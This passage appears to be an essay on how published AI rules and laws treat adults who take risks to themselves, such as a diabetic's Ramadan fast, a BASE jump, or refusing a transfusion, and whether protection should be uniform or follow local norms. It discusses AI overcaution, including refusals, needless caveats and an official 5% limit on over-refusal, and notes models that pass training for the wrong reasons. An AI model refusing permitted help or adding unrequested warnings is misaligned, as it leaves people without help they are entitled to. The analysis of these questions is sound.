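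Some adults will get the teenagers' rules too. OpenAI was introducing a system that estimates users' ages, and said it would treat people as under 18 when it was not confident about their age, while giving adults ways to verify it. A 30-year-old skydiver mistaken for a teenager could not get help with BASE jumping until they verified their age. This is soft paternalism, because the restriction lasts only until users show that they are adults, but it is a nuisance for adults who would rather not prove their age.

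A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is built on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the older text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking of authority was fundamentally unchanged and that the "red-line" principles, which include the localization rule, had not changed at all. The rule on controlling the side effects of an assistant's actions, however, dropped from root to user level.

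The rewrite is more explicit about paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and let them reconsider, but it may not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. That would rule out the reasoning behind Israel's Patient's Rights Act, under which a committee may overrule a patient it expects to consent afterward.

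The new text also gives some support to local norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms and now treats this as part of acting with care. The default may mean little more than good manners, but where people expect relatives to take part in medical decisions, it could also lead an assistant to suggest that a patient consult her family first. A new section on context supports the user's-values view, because it explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what a particular person wants. OpenAI's examples may not help much when local norms and the user's values conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

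### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. Anthropic relies less on ranked rules than OpenAI does, and more on explaining its reasons and asking Claude to use judgement. It is also more direct about choices that mainly affect the person making them. If someone wants to take up a "legal but very dangerous activity", Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. When a lawful activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic counts needless caveats, unrequested moralising and refusals based on unlikely harms as failures.

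A company building on Claude can restrict the topics Claude discusses, but whatever the company wants, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, and give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. Users can ask Claude to stop recommending professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided nothing suggests they are in danger.

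Anthropic's guidance on dangerous activities depends on local law because it refers to "legal" activities. It clearly asks Claude to respect a BASE jumper's decision to jump in Lauterbrunnen, where the sport is legal, but may not cover the same person's decision to jump in Yosemite, where it is generally illegal, although the risk could be identical. Similarly, a Sikh wearing a turban can legally ride a motorcycle without a helmet in Britain, but generally not in Germany. The constitution also doesn't specify which country's law applies when a Norwegian in Oslo plans a jump in California. The most sensible choice is the law of the place where the user will act, since they could be arrested there.

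Anthropic does not tell Claude to stop respecting people's decisions whenever a law forbids them, and one word of an example is not enough to infer that it does. The reason for the law should matter. The ban in Chamonix followed a crash into a chalet, so Claude would have good reason to discourage a jump there for other people's sake. If a ban exists only to protect the jumper, Claude has a legal risk to mention but no new reason to think that someone else should decide.

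Claude usually can't check who is writing to it, so Anthropic suggests in its constitution for Claude that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. The constitution applies this mainly to harm to others. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer, while others are safe enough to answer even if most senders have bad intentions.

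The exercise also applies to risks to oneself. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to get through a day without food or water. Many will be preparing for a religious fast, some will want to lose weight, and a few will have an eating disorder. A refusal would leave most of them without help and probably stop very few. An answer that explains who should not fast and when to stop, and adds a sentence for anyone who is afraid of eating again, would help nearly everyone. If 1,000 people ask how much of a medicine would be fatal, withholding the number is easier to justify, because one death matters far more than everyone else's curiosity.

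Localization can enter this exercise unintentionally. The 1,000 people who ask about fasting in Arabic just before Ramadan differ from the 1,000 who ask in Finnish in November. If, hypothetically, 10 people in the Arabic-speaking group and 200 in the Finnish-speaking group had an eating disorder, the best single response would differ between the groups, and a Finnish-speaking Muslim would be treated with more suspicion than an Arabic speaker with the same plan. This statistical profiling does little harm if it only affects which warning comes first, but a lot if it determines whether the user gets help. A user can partly escape it by explaining why they are fasting, because Claude should then imagine only the people who would give that explanation.

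Anthropic asks Claude to avoid reducing the world's diversity and to act in ways that people from many traditions could accept, although critics consider such guidance too Western.

### What other developers publish

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter. Gemini should not give instructions for suicide or other self-harm, including eating disorders, or make medical claims that contradict the scientific consensus. Google gives little guidance there on how Gemini should respond to an informed adult who has chosen a lawful risk.

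Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models forbids people to use them to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The terms of use of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also regulate what users may do. Neither company appears to have published a counterpart to the Model Spec or Claude's constitution, which makes their assistants harder to criticise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that publishing the intended behaviour helps people tell whether what a model does is deliberate or a mistake. If Meta's assistant refuses to discuss a Ramadan fast, outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta intended it to.

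In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that has providers test their models on two sets of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit is an unusual official restriction on overcaution, though the document deals more with political and discriminatory content than with personal risk.

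### Legal duties to protect users

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond in human-like ways and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not those that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant that some people treat as a friend may well be covered. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has required AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November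 2025.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a more intrusive approach in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, if a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers would also have to watch for extreme emotions and dependence, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

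The main difference between California's law and the Chinese draft is that Californian users get a crisis line number, while the Chinese draft would have someone else called about the user. Contacting someone else could save a person who would never call a crisis line, but it could also endanger a person whose family is the cause of their despair. Users who know about the rule may also stop confiding in the assistant.

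The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent crisis protocol. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot designed to talk vulnerable users into starving themselves would almost certainly break this rule. But the ban does little to restrain well-meant manipulation. For example, it probably would not cover a chatbot that exaggerated the dangers of a religious fast to keep a healthy user eating, because the user would seldom suffer significant harm.

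European liability law may push developers towards more caution. A revised directive on defective products explicitly covers software and includes medically recognised psychological injury. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured user might argue that an assistant was defective because it failed to warn them, while a user who received unnecessary warnings would have no injury to claim for.

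These laws mainly address suicide, self-harm, manipulation and children. They leave developers to decide how assistants should respond to a competent adult who fasts, goes cliff jumping or refuses medical treatment, although a company worried about lawsuits might extend its self-harm protocol to all three.

### Published rules and actual behaviour

OpenAI does not claim that its models always follow the Model Spec. In the Spec, it usually aims to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of what its models currently do. Training can lag behind a revision, accidentally teach something inconsistent with the rules, or miss unusual situations. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. After the October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*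 (2026), a Chinese news report.

The company also tests its models against the rules. In March 2026 it released a set of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. OpenAI reported that newer models broadly did better than older ones, but acknowledged that judging older models by more recent rules slightly exaggerated the improvement. A few examples per rule can't show that a model is equally protective in every country. To test this, researchers have to send the same risky request many times and change only where the user is from, as some of the experiments discussed later do.

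A product could behave differently from its model's published rules even if the model followed them perfectly. The Model Spec describes the model, while ChatGPT also includes memory, monitoring and age prediction. If two users get different answers about the same jump, the cause may be a saved memory about one of them or an age prediction for the other.

### Three users under these rules

OpenAI's rule on medical advice is fairly clear that the assistant should explain the risks to the user with insulin-treated diabetes who plans to fast for Ramadan, and refer them to a doctor, without setting their doses. A company building an app for diabetes clinics could override that rule and allow more specific advice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic would have the assistant respect an informed decision to fast. Neither company settles whether the assistant should bring up the religious exemption unasked,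 or whether it should repeat the warning each day to a user who returns daily throughout the month.

The rules are harder to apply to the skydiver's request. One of OpenAI's root rules forbids detailed steps for activities that are illicit or "could harm people or property". Taken literally, this would stop ChatGPT from teaching anyone to ski, so the chainsaw example, which accounts for danger and skill, is probably a better guide. Another root rule tells the assistant to refuse once a user reveals an illegal plan. ChatGPT could therefore help the skydiver with a legal jump at Lauterbrunnen but refuse to help with a similar, illegal jump in Yosemite. Anthropic's guidance leaves Claude more discretion, but neither company explains how an assistant should treat a law meant only to protect the person who breaks it.

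The user who wants to refuse blood transfusions in writing may run into OpenAI's self-harm rule, which forbids the assistant to enable self-harm and does not address refusals of life-saving treatment. Someone who writes "I would rather die than have a transfusion" could easily set off a response meant for suicidal users. That response would be wrong for a person who wants to live and objects to one treatment, and whose refusal many courts would uphold. The assistant should help with the document and suggest that a doctor or lawyer check it. The published rules are much less useful if the message comes from the patient's brother, who says that he makes the family's medical decisions. OpenAI wants the assistant to support users' relationships and leave major decisions to users, but here the user is not the patient.

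## The case for one standard everywhere

Under OpenAI's fairness rule, a model should apply the same standards to similar situations, but the rule doesn't specify which situations are similar. Supporters of the one-standard view say that, for risks to oneself, two users are in similar situations if they face the same danger, understand it equally well and are equally free to choose, whatever their nationality or their neighbours' opinions. A person on insulin whose blood sugar falls far enough will lose consciousness in Jakarta just as in Oslo, so an assistant should be equally ready to warn and help them in either city. Local facts still matter when they change the danger.

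### Two forms of the view

A single worldwide standard could follow either soft or hard paternalism, which would produce very different assistants. Under soft paternalism, the assistant checks that the user knows the danger and is choosing freely, and then helps. Under hard paternalism, it withholds the plan or refuses once the risk passes a fixed level, however well the user understands it. A small example of the hard form is the instruction in *When AI Gives Advice* never to advise skipping meals.

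Wanting a single standard is no reason to prefer a strict one or a permissive one. Suppose an assistant refuses to discuss fasting with 5% of Norwegian users and 30% of Indonesian users who have the same medical history. The developer could end the difference by cutting the Indonesian rate to 5%, raising the Norwegian rate to 30%, or refusing everybody. All three changes would treat the two groups equally. Brian Barry's objection to the Sikh helmet exemption likewise left open whether the law should be stricter or looser for everyone.

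Choosing between the forms requires a separate judgment about how to weigh an adult's decision against their safety. Companies that ignore this question may drift towards protection, because injured users are more likely to sue than users who are needlessly refused help, which makes a cautious standard the cheapest one to apply everywhere.

### Equal treatment for the same bodily risk

The argument from equality has three premises:

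1. An assistant should treat two users differently only if there is a relevant difference between them.
2. The relevant differences are how much danger the user is in, and whether the user is competent, informed and free.
3. Nationality, language and religion do not in themselves change any of these.

An assistant should not vary its protective behaviour with a user's nationality, language or religion. For example, twin brothers with type 1 diabetes, one living in Karachi and the other in Manchester, might both ask about fasting. The assistant might bluntly warn the twin in Manchester that it could kill him, but give the twin in Karachi tips for the sunset meal because it assumes that people there will fast anyway. The twin in Karachi would then have less protection than his brother only because of what his neighbours do.

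Few people would dispute the first premise. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the Convention (prohibition of discrimination)* describes direct discrimination in similar terms, as treating people in "analogous, or relevantly similar situations" differently because of an identifiable characteristic. States may do so only with an objective and reasonable justification. The convention binds governments, not chatbots, but its test is a useful statement of what equality requires.

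The second premise is easier to attack, and the best-known case against it comes from the same court. Greek law barred anyone with a serious criminal conviction from becoming a chartered accountant. Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, had been convicted for refusing to wear a military uniform, which his religion forbade. Greece applied the rule to him as it would have to a thief, and the court ruled against Greece. In a passage quoted in Minority Rights Group's *Thlimmenos v Greece* (2000), the court held that states also discriminate when, without good reason, they "fail to treat differently persons whose situations are significantly different".

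A uniform refusal to discuss going without water could be unfair to some people. It would inconvenience a dieter but leave an observant Muslim without help to carry out a religious duty. Even a neutral test can be unfair if its designers had only some people in mind. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2007 that Czech schools had discriminated against Roma children by using intelligence tests designed for the majority population, which sent a disproportionate number of them to special schools. A filter for eating disorders that treats every dry fast as a symptom would similarly misclassify Muslims fasting during Ramadan.

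Supporters of one standard can accept much of this. Thlimmenos won because of what he had done and why. A Finnish convert to Islam can explain her reasons for fasting as well as someone born in Cairo can. His case therefore supports taking into account what a user says, but not which country the user is in.

The objection is fairly easy to answer under the choice-leaning form, because the assistant asks everyone the same questions and helps anyone who answers satisfactorily, without ranking their reasons. It is harder to answer under the protection-leaning form. An assistant that makes an exception for a sincere believer has started to fit its protection to the user's values, but if it makes no exception, its developer has to argue that the danger justifies the unequal burden. Developers can sometimes make that argument. In 2014 the European court upheld France's ban on covering the face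 in public, even though it accepted that the ban had particular negative effects on some Muslim women.

### Rights that do not depend on nationality

An assistant that refused everybody would treat all users equally, but an argument from human rights can set a minimum standard of treatment. According to this argument, every adult has certain rights simply as a person, including a say over what happens to their own body, and companies should respect those rights wherever they do business, even where the local government does not. If both claims are true, an assistant should not give a user's decision less respect because of the user's nationality.

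The claim about bodies has strong legal backing. In Pindo Mulla's case, the European Court of Human Rights called free and informed consent a "universally recognised rule". Some people who study AI developers support the claim about companies. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues regret that Anthropic's 2026 constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the previous version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They think international rights law would give Claude a common language for countries with different legal systems. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues want Anthropic to commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, partly because that would keep its conduct consistent "across geographies".

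Neither group discusses dangerous fasts or cliff jumps, and the argument is weaker in those cases. A right to refuse treatment prevents other people from doing something to a patient's body, but it does not obviously include a right to an AI assistant's help with a dangerous activity.

Where the argument applies, it favours the choice-leaning form, with real checks. In *Arskaya v. Ukraine* (2013), a man with a serious respiratory illness died after repeatedly refusing treatment. He had shown signs of mental disorder, but his doctors took his refusals at face value. The European court held that they should have taken a clear position on whether he was able to make a valid refusal. So a state can violate human rights by accepting a choice too readily as well as by overriding one, and an assistant that drafted any document for anyone who asked could not claim to be following human rights law.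 But the law gives little support for overriding competent adults once the checks are complete.

An obvious objection is that human rights courts tolerate national differences, a latitude that European judges call the margin of appreciation. In Pindo Mulla's case, the French government intervened to argue for a wide margin, on the grounds that European states disagree about when doctors are liable for treating a patient without consent. Pindo Mulla argued for a very narrow one, saying that most European states never let anyone override a competent patient's valid refusal. The court upheld the basic right but let each state decide the legal force of advance directives, which is largely why Leif Lindholm's family lost against Denmark. If the court lets Spain and Denmark differ, a Californian company may seem presumptuous in treating Spaniards and Danes alike.

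But the court gives this latitude to states, which have to organise hospitals and answer to voters. An AI company does neither, and helping a Dane write down what he wants does not interfere with Danish hospitals. Its assistant can tell him that the document may not bind his doctors and still help him as readily as it would help a Spaniard.

The objection does hold on a narrower point, because human rights law sets only a minimum and much of what assistants do lies above it. No treaty specifies whether an assistant should warn a skydiver once or three times, or how high a risk must be before it suggests seeing a doctor.

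### People who dissent from their own culture

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, argued in the 1990s that minority cultures deserve special rights because people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices. Susan Moller Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, replied that defenders of such rights pay too little attention to who holds power inside a group. She wrote that male elites around the world answer complaints about women's rights with "But this is our culture". Much of the pressure on women comes at home, where outsiders rarely see it. Avigail Eisenberg (2009), in *Identity and liberal politics*, calls this the problem of minorities within minorities.

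Okin and Kymlicka disagreed less than the dispute suggests. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) warned that indifference to human rights leaves the weak exposed to powerful members of their own communities. He also observed that arguments about whether rights fit a tradition are often really about who gets to interpret that tradition.

One argument for a single standard starts from the fact that every culture includes people who reject some of its norms. An assistant that adjusts its protection to those norms strengthens the side that already has more power. Dissenters may have nobody nearby to ask, so they have the most to lose if the assistant repeats what their relatives say. On this view, how protective an assistant is should not depend on the norms around the user.

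In an invented case, Amina is 19, healthy, and lives with her parents in a town where everyone she knows fasts for Ramadan. She no longer wants to fast, and asks an assistant how to get through the month. If the assistant follows local norms, it may give her tips for managing thirst or suggest that she talk to an imam about her doubts. If it treats her as it would anyone else, it will ask what she wants to do. It can then help her think about whether it is safe to tell her parents, and how to eat without being noticed if it isn't. It should also mention that eating in public during Ramadan is an offence in some countries.

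Her case shows that an assistant should not infer what a person wants from where she grew up. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2018, in a dispute over a will. A Muslim man in Greece had chosen to leave everything to his wife under ordinary Greek law, but the Greek courts overrode his choice and applied Sharia law to his estate because he was a Muslim. His widow lost most of it, and the European court found that this was discrimination. According to *Diversity Within Minority Groups*, a guide from the United Nations System Staff College (UNSSC), individuals also have the right not to identify with a minority group at all.

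However, Amina's case does not show that everyone should get the same amount of protection. Her sister, who may want to fast, has an equal claim to good advice. An assistant that followed each sister's own values would serve them both, so the argument weakens the local-standard view more than it supports the one-standard view. It is also awkward for the protection-leaning form, because some dissenters want to take more risk than their families approve of, and an assistant that refuses to help them sides with their families. Examples include a convert whose secular family thinks fasting is foolish and a cautious couple's son who wants to climb Everest.

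Chandran Kukathas, Okin's most determined critic, accepted that cultures often treat women badly, but in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?* (2001) he objected to the remedy. He argued that a state strong enough to correct the elites of every community may serve its own interests or fall under the control of other elites. He gave the example of Australian governments that took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families, mostly in the belief that this was good for the children. He also thought that dismissing women's preferences as the product of their upbringing denies them a voice. In his view, the wider society should tolerate a community as long as its members go along with its ways and are free to leave.

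The freedom to leave is often of little use. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* describes the standard feminist reply, that women in minority cultures may lack the means to leave and may lose property or custody of their children if they do. Amina would probably lose her home if she left. But an assistant is in a better position than the state Kukathas feared, because it can answer her privately without forcing anything on her family. Honest information about her options makes leaving easier, which Kukathas should welcome.

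His point about voice still applies. An assistant that treated the sister's fast as a sign of indoctrination would fail her as badly as a norm-following assistant fails Amina. Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, calls that attitude patronising. He points to Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who wore headscarves partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated, while many French feminists saw the headscarves only as subordination.

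### Gaming and auditing

Another argument for one standard is that an assistant can rarely check what users say about themselves. If protection depends on those claims, users have a reason to say whatever gets them the answer they want. Suppose an assistant plans BASE jumps for people in Switzerland but not in the United States. Someone in the United States could get a plan by claiming to be in Switzerland. The restriction would then fall on honest users and those who didn't know the trick.

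Varying standards are also harder to audit. Under a single standard, a tester can change only the user's stated country in a prompt and see whether the assistant becomes more or less protective. If it does, and local facts don't explain the difference, the tester has found a fault. Under local standards, the tester first has to know how protective the assistant should be in each country. For 100 requests and 50 countries, that means up to 5,000 judgements where 100 might have been enough, and people in those countries may disagree about many of them.

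Mor and colleagues support part of this argument when they note that fixed rules generally give people more certainty than flexible standards do, and that it is easier to monitor how rules are applied. They undermine another part by adding that rules are easier to get round. If an assistant refuses to discuss fasting with anyone on insulin, some users will not mention the insulin and will get advice meant for someone at much lower risk. Hiding insulin use is worse than making a false claim about nationality, because the assistant loses the fact it most needs.

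A single standard therefore removes one reason for users to lie but leaves others. A single standard that leans toward user choice leaves fewer, since users who expect help after an honest answer have little to gain from hiding an illness. Predictability is still the least important of the four arguments, because a predictable rule can be wrong, and an assistant that trusts most of what users say will never be hard to fool.

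### Whose standard would it be?

Critics suspect that a uniform default would come from the West. Kymlicka quotes the legal scholar Shelley Wright's summary of their case, that human rights have "a very specific history" tied to white, male, middle-class Europe. *Political Morality and Culture*, a review of two books on women's rights, criticizes philosophers for typically assuming, without proper argument, that their conception of justice applies everywhere. Both forms of the one-standard view can raise the same suspicion. An adult who weighs the odds and decides alone is more familiar in Stockholm than in a village where families make such decisions together. A fixed limit on risk may reflect American lawsuits more than what users want. Researchers have also measured a Western lean in models' advice.

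An idea's place of origin does not show whether it is right, and people outside the West have often claimed these rights for themselves. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, a critical reply to Okin, Homi Bhabha remarks that liberalism is not such a "foreign" value for many post-colonial peoples. Okin cites the programme that governments adopted at the 1995 United Nations women's conference in Beijing. It allows that cultural and religious backgrounds "must be borne in mind" but requires every state to protect all human rights regardless, and Okin credits activists from poorer countries with its strong wording. Judges in Japan and India have upheld a patient's right to refuse medical treatment under their own countries' laws.

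Some of the resistance to a single standard is about who enforces it. Kymlicka describes American Indian leaders who endorsed the rights in the United States Constitution but did not want the Supreme Court to apply them to their tribes, because that court had approved the seizure of their land. Many were willing to answer to an international body instead. Similarly, someone in Nairobi might agree that an assistant should inform people and respect their decisions, and still resent a company in San Francisco for deciding the details alone. A good response would be to let people from more countries help write the standard. A separate standard for Kenya would not resolve the complaint if the same company wrote it.

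The case for one standard also depends on what the standard requires. Parekh would have liberal societies insist on certain basic rights "but go no further". Under a short standard, the assistant explains the danger, checks that the decision is the user's own and then respects it. People have to accept relatively little, and a user can still freely hand the decision to her family. A standard that leans towards protection requires much more, because everyone has to accept somebody's judgement of which risks are worth taking.

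### What the three users would get

In the choice-leaning form, the assistant would plainly warn the adult with insulin-treated diabetes who plans to fast for Ramadan, remind them of the religious exemption and then help them prepare, provided the fast is their own wish. An atheist on the same insulin who wanted to try a dry fast would get the same help, without the religious information. In the protection-leaning form, the assistant would tell both to see a doctor and decline to help them prepare, which is stricter than the clinicians' own guidelines.

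A choice-leaning assistant would ask the skydiver about training and experience, say how much deadlier BASE jumping is than skydiving, and suggest learning from an experienced jumper. It would also explain the law where the skydiver plans to jump and help prepare for a legal jump. A protection-leaning assistant would refuse, but its developer would then have to treat other sports consistently. An attempt on Everest is far deadlier than one BASE jump, so an assistant that won't help with a single jump shouldn't help anyone train for Everest either. Few developers would want to defend that, and if they exempt mountaineering because people admire it, their standard depends on social approval again.

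The two forms differ most over the adult who wants to refuse a blood transfusion. A choice-leaning assistant would check that the refusal is informed, current and free of pressure, and then draft it. A protection-leaning assistant would decline because the person could bleed to death. Its defenders could still appeal to equality or predictability, since it would decline for everyone, but not to human rights, which protect a competent adult's refusal of treatment.

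## The case for following local norms

Supporters of local norms doubt that one company could write a standard that suits all its users. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects an assumption it sees behind that ambition, that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree about ethics. It argues that societies hold together through laws, customs and compromise despite lasting disagreement, and that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting, as people do.

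A group of researchers writing in their own names, most of them at Google DeepMind, would give the assistant information about the user's region, local customs and holidays. Communities could shape the norms of the systems they use, while the company behind the underlying model would keep some basic safety limits for everyone. The researchers point out that many cultures rank sacred values above survival, though they don't discuss dangerous fasts or cliff jumps. If they are right, an assistant that assumes every user's first aim is to stay alive favors some cultures' values over others'.

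### Whose norms count as local

"Local norms" could mean the law, the opinion of most people, or standards written by local experts or communities. These can conflict. Suppose a woman in Indonesia with type 1 diabetes plans to fast for Ramadan. The law doesn't stop her. Most people around her are also fasting and may admire her for it. A doctor using the international guidelines might strongly advise her against fasting. An assistant told to follow local norms could therefore stay silent, encourage her or warn her.

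The law is the easiest source of local norms to look up, but it rarely covers how firmly anyone should warn an adult. Majority opinion covers more, though pollsters seldom ask about such warnings. Experts can write detailed rules, but someone has to decide which experts to use.

An earlier work by Leibo's group, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), would divide authority over how an assistant behaves. Governments would set overarching standards, communities and app developers would adapt the assistant to their setting, and users could personalise it within the limits set by norms and these larger bodies. This gives users the least power, which is a problem when the risk is mainly their own.

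### No default is neutral

An assistant that leaves a decision to the patient expresses a view about who should decide, and so does one that suggests asking her family. Leibo and colleagues use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" moral principles, such as preventing harm, and the "thick" moralities of particular communities, with their own ideas of duty, honour and piety. They argue that people who try to write down only thin principles always bring in some of their own thick morality. For example, communities that agree on preventing harm may disagree about whether missing a religious fast is a harm.

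Some evidence suggests that Claude leans this way. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey with national averages from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and furthest from those of Libya and Pakistan. The United States was 14th closest. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of the national averages.

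Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for personal advice and added a label naming one of 12 countries. This slightly changed Claude's tone, but the advice implied the same position in three-quarters of the comparisons. Only 3.5% of the responses deferred to the user's culture or values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) likewise found that language models' advice favours individualist values over those of users from collectivist societies.

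The claim that Claude is more extreme than any country deserves less weight for several reasons. Pourdavood deliberately picked questions on which countries disagree. A national average also can't reach the end of a scale unless everyone gives the same answer, so an ordinary German with firm opinions would also fall outside the range of national averages on many questions. Few of the questions concern risks to oneself. When asked whether suicide is justifiable, Claude chose 3 on a scale where 10 means always, which is not a radical defence of autonomy.

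Even if Claude's defaults lean towards northern Europe, local defaults aren't necessarily better. A default based on what most Egyptians think would not be neutral towards the Egyptians who disagree. A company therefore has to defend its standard with reasons rather than by calling it neutral.

### Are AI constitutions too Western?

In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Amanda Askell, its main author, that Claude's constitution is recognisably "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and has little about social harmony. The text partly supports him. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists values that Claude may have to weigh against each other, including individual privacy, individual wellbeing and people's right to self-determination. The list also includes benefits to society and the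 protection of vulnerable groups, but not family or harmony.

Askell replied that values such as honesty and respect are shared across much of the world. She wants Claude to resemble a traveller whom people in many countries like and consider good, even though they disagree with some of the traveller's values. She added that pretending to share all of a host's values can be insulting. If a business deploys Claude in a country where social harmony matters more, it can tell Claude to emphasise harmony, within Anthropic's limits.

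Anthropic has also started meeting with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). The company hopes these meetings may inform the constitution, but it does not intend to align Claude with any one tradition. One participant told Scientific American that everybody at his meeting wanted to listen, but that it was unclear how anyone would use what they had heard. OpenAI's localization policy lets language and tone vary by country, but not the substance of the facts.

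The traveller is a good model for an assistant's manners but gives little guidance on how serious a personal risk must be before the assistant speaks up. A guest in a house where everyone is fasting still has to decide whether to tell a diabetic host to eat. Customization can change that threshold, but the decision then belongs to the business that deploys the assistant, which may know no more than Anthropic does about what local people want. The consultations could improve the constitution, although the people consulted have no vote on it.

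Both models that Pourdavood tested came out in 2025, before the current constitution, so his results can't show whether it has made Claude less Western. They also can't separate the effect of a constitution from that of mostly English training data, as he acknowledges.

### A foreign company's authority

Societies work out through their own institutions how to weigh life against faith, or a patient's wishes against a family's. One argument for following local norms is that a company that settles such questions for everyone takes over a decision that isn't its to make. In Kenya, for example, legislators answer to voters and doctors answer to a licensing body, but no Kenyan elected or licensed the people in San Francisco who decide when an assistant should warn, refuse or suggest talking to a relative.

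*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes distributing that power among many legitimate institutions, which would adapt a variety of models for particular communities. The models' objectives would be open to scrutiny, and users would have real choice instead of "silent paternalism". Some critics would keep a common document but let outsiders check it. In the Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, a member of the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, draws on four years of judging how Facebook and Instagram meet their human rights obligations.

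The argument is convincing for public institutions, because a company has no business deciding how Danish hospitals should treat advance directives. It is much weaker for a competent adult's own decision to fast or jump. If the company has no authority to decide for her, that doesn't give the authority to her neighbours, and Mill would have said it belongs to her.

Supporters of local norms can reply that many users reveal almost nothing about themselves, so someone has to choose a default for how the assistant treats them. A default chosen by people in the user's own country has a better claim to legitimacy than one chosen abroad. That is a good reason to involve local people in setting defaults, but it doesn't justify holding a user to the default once she has explained what she wants.

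### Whether people follow advice that fits their customs

Leibo and colleagues warn that uniform AI systems will provoke resistance and erode trust, but they offer no data on whether people follow such systems' advice. Some data comes from medicine, where a 2014 Cochrane review covered 33 trials of health education adapted to the cultures of ethnic-minority patients with type 2 diabetes. At three and six months, patients who received the adapted education had HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points lower than patients who got usual care. Some of that benefit may have come from the extra attention they received.

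A London study published in 2010 is closer to the case of the diabetic user. Some patients attended a session on fasting safely, and their episodes of low blood sugar fell from nine before Ramadan to five during it. Among patients who did not attend, episodes rose from nine to 36. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so those who attended may have been more careful anyway.

Both findings support advice that fits what people actually do. But the London clinic was following its patients' practice rather than British norms, since most people in Britain don't fast for Ramadan. An assistant that followed the majority in each country would offer this help in Jakarta but might withhold it in London, where it apparently worked.

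Supporters of local norms cite culturally competent care as a precedent, since doctors and nurses already learn to consider a patient's beliefs, language and family. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman and colleagues suggested in 1978 that clinicians ask patients what they think caused their illness and what they fear most about it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has included a 16-question cultural interview since 2013. In both cases, clinicians ask the individual patient rather than look up what people from the patient's country believe.

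In 1998, Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García described a doctor who noticed a Latina patient moaning after surgery and remarked that she seemed to be in great pain. The nurse dismissed this, saying she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and knew that Hispanic patients exaggerate pain. An assistant could make the same mistake on a far larger scale if it warned users less because people in their country supposedly mind danger less.

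### Two attempts at local safety standards

Developers often pair an assistant with a guard model, a separate system that flags messages that break a safety policy. Two recent projects tested or built guard models for places where existing ones work poorly.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) began with questions that 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, had written to expose weaknesses in AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5, not the professionals, wrote the safety rules, using each question and its context to produce five to eight rules for answering it. Two other models then wrote conversations in which an assistant followed or broke the rules, and the team used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into ten African languages. The researchers asked 15 models to judge whether the assistant in each conversation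 had complied.

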